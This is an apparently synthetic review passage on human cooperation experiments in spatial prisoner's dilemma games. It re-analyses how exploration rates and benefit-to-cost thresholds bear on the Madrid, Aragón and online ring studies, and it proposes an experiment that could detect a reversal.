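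Participants were more likely to switch the further their payoff fell behind, and this relation was stronger when they could see their neighbours' earnings. In the fitted model, each extra point of difference raised the log-odds of switching by 0.064 when earnings were visible and by 0.026 when they were hidden. Participants who could not see their neighbours' earnings must have been responding to something else, such as their own low payoff, so about 40% of the apparent effect of comparing payoffs could have another cause. The β of Traulsen and colleagues may be too high for the same reason, since all of their students saw their neighbours' earnings.

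A second regression by Grujić and Lenaerts allows a rough estimate of u that takes habit into account. Having cooperated in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, and each cooperating neighbour raised it by 2.7 points. People would produce these coefficients if they repeated their own last choice 35% of the time, copied a random neighbour 11% of the time and chose independently the remaining 54% of the time. If the repeated choices do not count as updates, u is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.11), or about 0.83. Grujić and Lenaerts do not make this calculation, and it ignores the moody pattern. Stable differences between people could also look like habit. The estimate still suggests that the high rates of 2010 were not peculiar to that experiment.

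In this calculation, people choosing independently would cooperate only about 40% of the time without information on earnings and 33% with it. Mittal and colleagues found a similar tendency to defect when they applied their method to behavioural rules from earlier experiments. They estimated that about 28% of people would cooperate if neighbours had no influence, and that neighbours add about seven percentage points. On denser networks, cooperation would rise by about 0.6 percentage points per additional neighbour if people respond to the *number* of cooperating neighbours, but would not change if they respond to the *fraction*.

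One half is thus a doubtful neutral baseline for people. But the rise from 28% to 35% does not show that selection favours cooperation, because it measures how people respond to what their neighbours do, not to what their neighbours earn.

### Rates that change with time and payoffs

Most of the models use a constant exploration rate. In the 2010 experiment, however, switching by surrounded students declined over the 25 rounds, although it remained substantial. Nearly all of these students were defectors, so they may have become less willing to try cooperation rather than less random in general. Because situations in which everyone nearby defects become more common as cooperation declines, the 25% average gives more weight to late rounds. It therefore probably understates exploration early in the game, when clusters would have had to form.

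Grujić and Lenaerts report that participants became less exploratory over time only when they could see earnings. They infer this from a fall in the standard error of the cooperation level in that treatment. But the standard error of a proportion also falls when the proportion moves away from one half, so declining cooperation could also explain the fall.

Exploration may also depend on the game. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) discusses the experiment in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues). Hou and colleagues report that in this experiment, unexplained switches to cooperation were more common when b/c was above k, and unexplained switches to defection were more common when it was not. Random draws that ignore payoffs would not produce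 this pattern. Hou and colleagues also cite the 2010 experiment as a case in which switches to defection were more frequent, but the rates were 28% and 25%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Hou and colleagues model exploration as a trial in which a player tries the other strategy for a while and keeps it if it earns more than the old one did. More trials make cooperation harder to sustain when the chance of starting one is constant. But if players who earn more start fewer trials, long trials can make cooperation easier to sustain, lowering the threshold for b/c to less than half the number of neighbours. Players surrounded by cooperators then seldom start trials, so the trials break up clusters of defectors more than clusters of cooperators.

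The 2010 data give little support to the idea that satisfied people explore less, since cooperators surrounded by cooperators earned three times as much as defectors surrounded by defectors, yet switched about as often. But there were only 45 such decisions, and the temptation to defect could have hidden the effect.

### A measured rate beside the critical rate

The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection would favour cooperation, assuming the estimates are right and people follow death-birth updating under weak selection. The last column applies the exact condition of Allen and colleagues to the 16-person lattice, a calculation they did not do themselves.

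| Exploration rate u | Source of the rate | Threshold for b/c, large tree with k = 4 | Threshold for b/c, 4 × 4 lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | For comparison | 4 | 7 |
| 0.30 | Unexplained choices, round 25 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| 0.50 | Surrounded defectors | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.76 | Unexplained choices, start of the game | 22 | 33 |

In the students' game, b/c was 3. Hou and colleagues state that it was above k, but the payoffs do not support this. Selection would oppose cooperation on either network even if nobody explored, so the game has no critical exploration rate. By this theory, fixed neighbours gave the students no advantage for exploration to remove. The simulations in which players copy their best neighbour suggest otherwise for large lattices, so this conclusion depends on the update rule.

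On the large tree, the critical rate is 0.12 for b/c = 5 and 0.49 for b/c = 10. The measured rate of 0.50 is above both, so selection would oppose cooperation in both games. The result for b/c = 10 is weak, because even a slight overestimate of exploration would reverse it. The result for b/c = 5 would hold even if nearly three quarters of the apparently random switches had some other cause, provided that people made all their non-random decisions by copying neighbours as the model assumes.

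That proviso is the main reason to treat the comparison as only a rough guide. Students who switch for their own reasons are not copying neighbours either, so leaving their switches out of u does not make them imitate as the theory assumes. The structure coefficient also requires an update rule that treats cooperation and defection the same except for their payoffs, but defectors were less likely to switch than cooperators at equal payoffs. Finally, the thresholds describe long-run averages, and cooperation was still declining when the students stopped after 25 rounds.

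## Network experiments with people and what the reversal implies for reading them

In most laboratory experiments, people cooperated no more when they kept the same network neighbours than when their neighbours changed every round. Frequent exploration could explain this, but people may also not copy successful neighbours at all, or the experimenters may have chosen games in which no network would help. Any explanation also has to account for an experiment published in 2014 that found more cooperation in fixed networks.

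### A lattice of 169 students

The 16-person groups that Traulsen and colleagues studied left little room for clusters of cooperators. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a larger experiment from the same year, in which 169 students in Madrid played on a 13 × 13 lattice whose opposite edges join. Each student had eight neighbours and made one choice per round that applied to all eight. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero.

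The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds in which the computer reshuffled everyone's position each time, then 58 rounds with new fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50% in the first part and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% throughout the reshuffled part. In the last part it started at 32% but soon fell to about the same level as before, so the lattice made little lasting difference.

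*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, suggests that exploration prevented neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation over the time spans that experiments can cover. Clusters might still have formed later, but in Madrid cooperation levelled off and did not recover, which makes a late recovery less likely. The comparison with reshuffled neighbours is harder to interpret. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* points out that the same people played with both fixed and changing neighbours, and cooperation started lower in the third part, which shows that they had learned from the earlier parts.

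Depending on the part of the experiment, 91 to 125 of the 169 students were moody conditional cooperators, 41 to 74 nearly always defected, and three to nine nearly always cooperated. When positions changed every round, the conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation and became slightly less cooperative after meeting more cooperators. This suggests that they had been reciprocating when their neighbours were fixed, since there is no point in rewarding a neighbour who is about to leave.

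### 1,229 students on two networks

Simulations had suggested that networks with a few well-connected hubs should be especially good for cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. They randomly assigned 625 pupils to a 25 × 25 lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 to a network where each had between two and 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment.

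Cooperation followed almost the same path on both networks over 51 rounds. It started around 60%, dropped quickly to about 40%, then declined slowly to about 30%. In the 59 reshuffled rounds that followed, cooperation started low.

This matched a prediction in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), which modelled populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The response curves that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to their own data show why. Pupils responded only weakly to the *share* of their neighbours who cooperated, and people who respond this way behave much the same whether they have two neighbours or ten. On the lattice, after pupils had cooperated, their probability of cooperating again rose from 46% with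 no cooperating neighbours to 58% when all neighbours cooperated. After they had defected, their probability of cooperating fell from 35% to 20% over the same range. The curves for the other network were similar. If one ignores correlations between neighbours, the two sets of curves imply long-run cooperation of about 37% on the lattice and 39% on the unequal network.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that the payoff differences pupils saw did not predict their next choices. The pupils saw their neighbours' earnings adjusted for the number of links, so a hub did not look successful merely because it had many partners. This adjustment removes one of the main ways hubs help cooperation in simulations that add up payoffs.

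The experiment ran each network only once, so it provides two independent populations, however many people took part. It can rule out the very high cooperation that some simulations had predicted, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

### Rings that sustained cooperation

Rand and colleagues suspected that earlier games had offered too little benefit. They arranged people in rings, linked each person to the nearest one, two or three people on each side, and used donation games that they could compare directly with the rule b/c > k.

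In their first experiment, 109 students at Yale University played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation did not decline significantly when neighbours stayed the same, but fell when the computer reshuffled them. In the second half it was significantly higher with fixed neighbours (p = 0.039).

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds, in sessions of about 24. It combined two, four or six neighbours with benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 or 6, and added reshuffled versions of the three combinations in which b/c was greater than k. Each combination had four sessions. For a session of average size, the published regressions imply these levels of cooperation in the final round:

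| Treatment | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, b/c > k | 53% |
| Reshuffled neighbours, b/c > k | 42% |
| Fixed neighbours, b/c ≤ k | 36% |

Treatments with b/c > k had higher benefits on average, which could by itself encourage cooperation. After adjusting for b/c, Rand and colleagues still found a difference in cooperation in the final round, but it was barely significant (p = 0.047). The evidence for clustering was stronger. The share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours was about 14 percentage points higher than among a defector's when b/c exceeded k, with no such difference otherwise.

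### Was the benefit too small in the other experiments?

Rand and colleagues list six earlier experiments, including the Madrid lattice, whose games did not satisfy b/c > k. For games whose payoffs do not split into a benefit and a cost, they use an equivalent ratio, (T − S + R − P)/(T − S − R + P), which is 5.7 for the payoffs in Madrid and Aragón.

But the exact threshold for a finite population is higher than k, considerably so in small groups, and it sorts the experiments better:

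| Experiment | Neighbours k | b/c or equivalent | Exact threshold without exploration | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2010, 16 people | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| Madrid 2010, 169 people | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
| Aragón 2012, lattice of 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Fell to about 30% |
| Online rings 2014, about 24 people | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Online rings 2014, about 24 people | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
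| Brussels 2020, 16 people | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to about 30% |

The stability of the online rings comes from tests that pool all three combinations, so it may not hold for each one separately.

In the Brussels experiment described earlier, Grujić and Lenaerts chose a game with a ratio of 5 because it exceeded k. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation but observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts concluded that the rule may need revision. In a group of 16, however, the ratio would have had to exceed 7, so the theory did not predict that selection would favour cooperation there.

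The Aragón lattice is harder to explain this way, because its game did meet the exact condition. Rand and colleagues object that there was only one run, and that high-school pupils may explore more than older participants. They suggest something similar about an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, in which b/c was 5 and some participants had four neighbours, but nobody knew the payoffs in advance. People who have to discover how a game works are likely to try things out.

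A low benefit can therefore explain most of the null results and predicts the success of the online rings, but it cannot explain the Aragón lattice on its own.

### Did exploration remove the advantage?

If people explore often, fixed neighbours should help cooperation only in games where the benefit is large relative to the cost. In the Aragón experiment, even modest exploration would have removed the advantage. On a large square lattice under weak selection and death-birth updating, the threshold for the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c reaches 5.7 when the exploration rate u is just above 0.1.

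The pupils' fitted response curves suggest much more exploration than that. Defectors with no cooperating neighbours switched 35% of the time, and cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched 42% of the time. If these switches were random redraws, u would be 0.77, the sum of the two rates, because each redraw produces either cooperation or defection. The pupils surely had reasons for some of the switches, but exploration would still have removed the advantage if only one in seven had been random and everything else had been copying.

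The software also added a little exploration. When a pupil ran out of time, the computer repeated the pupil's last choice 90% of the time and picked the opposite 10% of the time. It made about 10% of all decisions this way, so it switched a pupil's choice in about 1% of all decisions.

The exploration account predicts that people in the successful treatments of 2014 explored less. This was true of cooperators surrounded by cooperators, who switched 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k, compared with 14.1% in the other treatments. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched at similar rates, 17.4% when b/c was above k and 15.7% otherwise. Rand and colleagues suggest that people explore more when they judge a game unfavourable to cooperation. If so, low exploration would partly be a result of good conditions, and one could not treat it as an independent cause.

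To check their results against the theory, Rand and colleagues assumed a switching rate of 5.1% in both directions, or u = 0.102. They reported thresholds of 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. Their formulas give 3.2 and 4.8 at that rate, but this small difference does not affect their conclusion and matters less than two of their assumptions.

They left out the more frequent switches from defection to cooperation, reasoning that these help cooperation. Such switches raise the number of cooperators, but they also weaken the correlation between neighbours' strategies. Counting both directions gives u = 0.225, which raises the threshold for two neighbours to 4.2, so the treatment with b/c = 4 falls just short.

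For four neighbours, they approximated the ring by a tree. But a ring on which people are linked to the nearest two on each side is full of triangles, which make exploration much more harmful. Applying the condition of Allen and colleagues to such a ring gives very different thresholds:

| Exploration rate u | Ring, k = 2 | Tree, k = 4 | Ring, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.102 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 0.225 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 40 |

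With b/c = 6, copying on a four-neighbour ring should therefore have failed to sustain cooperation at either rate. If cooperation was stable in that treatment, weak-selection copying with exploration does not explain it.

The amount of clustering supports the same conclusion. In rings of 24 people, death-birth copying at these exploration rates would in the long run make the share of cooperating neighbours higher for cooperators than for defectors, by roughly 40 to 55 percentage points when k = 2 and 25 to 35 points when k = 4. The observed difference was about 14 points, so cooperators did cluster, but less than copying would predict.

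Stable cooperation is also not necessarily favoured by selection. If the switches of surrounded players were random, 17.4/(17.4 + 5.1), or 77%, of the random draws were cooperative. Cooperation of about 53% would then be well below the neutral baseline, though it would be slightly above a baseline of one half. The experiment shows that fixed neighbours helped, because the reshuffled groups did worse, but it does not show whether selection favoured cooperation on the ring.

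### Do people copy at all?

In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) compared several update rules with data from three lattice experiments. They found no significant evidence that people copied their most successful neighbour or used pairwise comparison. Moody conditional cooperation fitted all three experiments.

If this is right, exploration cannot have reversed the effect of copying, because people did little copying. The theory's b/c thresholds would have no particular meaning for people, and fixed networks should make no difference, for the reasons given in the model of mixed types.

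The strongest form of this account conflicts with two later results. Grujić and Lenaerts found that people responded more strongly to payoff differences when they could see what their neighbours earned, so payoffs have some effect. A 2014 study found that outcomes in the same game differed depending on whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled.

Conditional cooperation is consistent with the second result if people reciprocate. Reshuffling prevents clusters from forming, but it also prevents people from rewarding or punishing the same neighbour later. Each person makes a single choice that applies to all their neighbours, so they can reciprocate more precisely with two neighbours than with six. A large benefit also gives people more reason to keep a neighbour's cooperation. Reciprocity should therefore work best with few neighbours and a high b/c, the same treatments that satisfy b/c >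 k. It would also produce some clustering, since reciprocators come to resemble their neighbours.

Rand and colleagues reply that repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation, because cooperation declined in earlier experiments that also had fixed neighbours. That is true, but most of those experiments had lower benefits or more neighbours, which would also weaken reciprocity.

They also describe how the rule b/c > k could arise without copying. A cooperator pays ck in total and receives b from each cooperating neighbour. If b is greater than ck, one cooperating neighbour is enough to leave the cooperator no worse off than if everybody had defected. People who cooperate as long as they at least break even would therefore follow the same rule. An occasional random defection by one neighbour would not stop them cooperating as long as another neighbour still cooperates, so exploration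 could matter much less than the copying theory predicts.

The 2014 result is therefore evidence that networks can matter to people, but it does not show that they matter because people copy each other. The null results do not show a reversal either. Showing one would require a game in which selection favours cooperation when people rarely explore. Among the experiments that found no network benefit, only the Aragón lattice clearly used such a game, and even there nobody observed what the same pupils would have done with less exploration.

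### A response model fitted to the Madrid data

Mittal and colleagues applied their expansion to the Madrid data to get their estimates of 28% cooperation without social influence and 35% with it. The calculation needs two descriptions of how people switched between cooperating and defecting, the first of which ignores their neighbours. On average, students who had just cooperated defected in the next round 51.0% of the time, and students who had just defected cooperated 20.2% of the time. If everyone switched independently at these rates, cooperation would settle at 20.2/(20.2 + 51.0), or 28.4%.

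In the second description, a cooperator switches with a probability of 58.7%, minus 3.1 percentage points for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector switches with a probability of 25.4%, plus 0.2 points for each. The parameter γ interpolates between the first description (γ = 0) and the second (γ = 1).

Everyone in Madrid had eight neighbours, so the data cannot show whether people respond to the number of cooperating neighbours or to their share. Mittal and colleagues calculated both. If the share matters, social influence adds 6.87 points on any network. If the number matters, it adds 2.16 points plus 0.589 points for each neighbour that people have on average:

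| People respond to | Cooperation with k = 4 | Cooperation with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The share of cooperating neighbours | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| The number of cooperating neighbours | 32.9% | 35.3% |

Doubling the number of neighbours changes cooperation by 2.4 points at most, and the shape of the network has no other effect. The Aragón data fit the version based on shares better. If people responded to numbers, pupils with 16 neighbours should have cooperated about eight points more than pupils with two, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no clear increase in cooperation as the number of neighbours rose.

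Taken at face value, the model supports weak network effects but does not describe a reversal. Its baseline is far below one half, so people lean towards defection before the model adds social influence, which then raises cooperation. In the copying model that Mittal and colleagues analyse with frequent exploration, the baseline is one half and social influence lowers cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma.

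The listed switching rates give a slope of 0.41 points per neighbour, not 0.589. Using the corrected slope lowers the predictions to 32.2% for four neighbours and 33.8% for eight.

A more basic problem is that the 28.4% baseline already includes social influence. The two average switching rates behind it come from students who had been watching their neighbours all along. When a group's cooperation is steady, as many people take up cooperation as give it up, so the average switching rates must reproduce the group's actual level of cooperation, whatever caused the switches. The baseline is therefore roughly the observed average, and adding the effect of neighbours to it counts that effect twice.

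The correction should then be close to zero, and the line for defectors seems to be the reason it is not. That line never falls below 25.4%, but defectors switched only 20.2% of the time on average, and a response cannot be above its own average in every situation. This mismatch produces nearly all of the predicted increase. A slope of about −2.3 points per cooperating neighbour, instead of +0.2, would remove the mismatch. It would also agree better with the original paper, which describes defectors as slightly less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours do. With that slope, the model predicts about 28% cooperation. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* also got 28% when it simulated its fitted rules for the first part of the experiment, and 22% for the third. An error in the slope is therefore probably the explanation, though this has not been proven.

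The expansion is another possible source of error, because the students' behaviour corresponds to γ = 1, where the neglected terms are not guaranteed to be small. They are probably small in this case, since solving the listed equations for eight neighbours without the expansion, while still treating neighbours as independent, gives 34.0% instead of 33.8%. The approximation works because the fitted responses are fairly flat, and it could fail for people who respond strongly to their neighbours.

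### An experiment that could detect a reversal

None of these experiments varied exploration. To test for a reversal, an experimenter would have to vary the exploration rate and measure whether payoffs push cooperation up or down at each rate.

A ring where each player has two neighbours would suit the test, because the theory for it is exact and even moderate exploration should matter. In each round, a random quarter of the players could reconsider their choice while the others kept theirs. With probability u, the computer would replace a reconsidering player's decision with a coin toss, and the result would stand until that player could next reconsider. Then u would be the share of updates made at random, as in the models, and a random change would last long enough to affect a cluster. Players would know that the computer makes some choices, but not which ones.

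Under weak-selection copying, selection on a large ring turns against cooperation at u = 0.2 when b/c = 4 and at u = 0.4 when b/c = 6. On a large random network where each player has three neighbours, the rates are 0.12 and 0.33. Players' own exploration counts toward these rates. If they already explore at u = 0.1, the experimenter needs to impose only 0.11 or 0.33 on the ring, respectively. If they explore at 0.225, the 2014 estimate, selection opposes cooperation at b/c = 4 even without imposed exploration. The experiment should therefore test each of several imposed rates at both ratios on both networks, and include reshuffled groups.

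To test whether selection favours cooperation, the experimenter could vary how much the game matters, by combining a fixed payment with game points that are worth little in some sessions and much more in others. The level of cooperation alone is not enough to go on, because people's own random choices may not be balanced between cooperating and defecting. If cooperation rises with the value of the points, payoffs favour it. In a reversal, cooperation would rise with the value of the points at low exploration rates and fall at high ones, but only on the fixed networks.

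The competing explanations predict different patterns. If people copy successful neighbours, the effect of payoffs should change sign near the calculated rates, and at lower rates on the random network than on the ring. If they reciprocate, imposed defections should disappoint neighbours and reduce cooperation, but there is no reason for the effect of payoffs to change sign at those rates. If people only need to break even, cooperation should depend mainly on whether b exceeds ck and on how often all of a person's neighbours defect at once.

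Such an experiment would need many participants, because the predicted effects are small. With c = 1 and a selection intensity of δ = 0.1, which is already strong for a weak-selection formula, payoffs change average cooperation on a large ring by these amounts:

| Total exploration rate u | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.7 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.4 | −0.6 points | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |

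The positive effects are much easier to detect than the negative ones that would complete the reversal. Players in the same session influence each other, so the number of sessions matters more than the number of decisions. The standard errors that Rand and colleagues report imply that cooperation in the final round varied between comparable sessions with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Averaging over many rounds might reduce this to 10. An experiment would then need about 44 sessions, or roughly 1,000 people, for each of the two point values to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points at the 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points, it would need about 4,400 sessions and more than 100,000 people for each.

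An experiment of ordinary size could therefore detect a reversal only if people respond to payoffs much more strongly than this. That is possible, since a little exploration lowered cooperation by 16 to 27 points in the strong-selection simulations of Ichinose and colleagues. But a weak reversal could still exist even if such an experiment found no effect at high exploration rates.

A cheaper approach would place each participant among computer players with scripted behaviour, which Rand and colleagues propose using to create clusters of cooperators. Each participant would then count as an independent observation. The experimenter could measure how payoffs, neighbours' choices and the participant's own last choice affect switching, then simulate whole networks of people who respond in that way. These simulations could determine the sign of selection very precisely, provided people treat scripted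 neighbours as they treat real ones.
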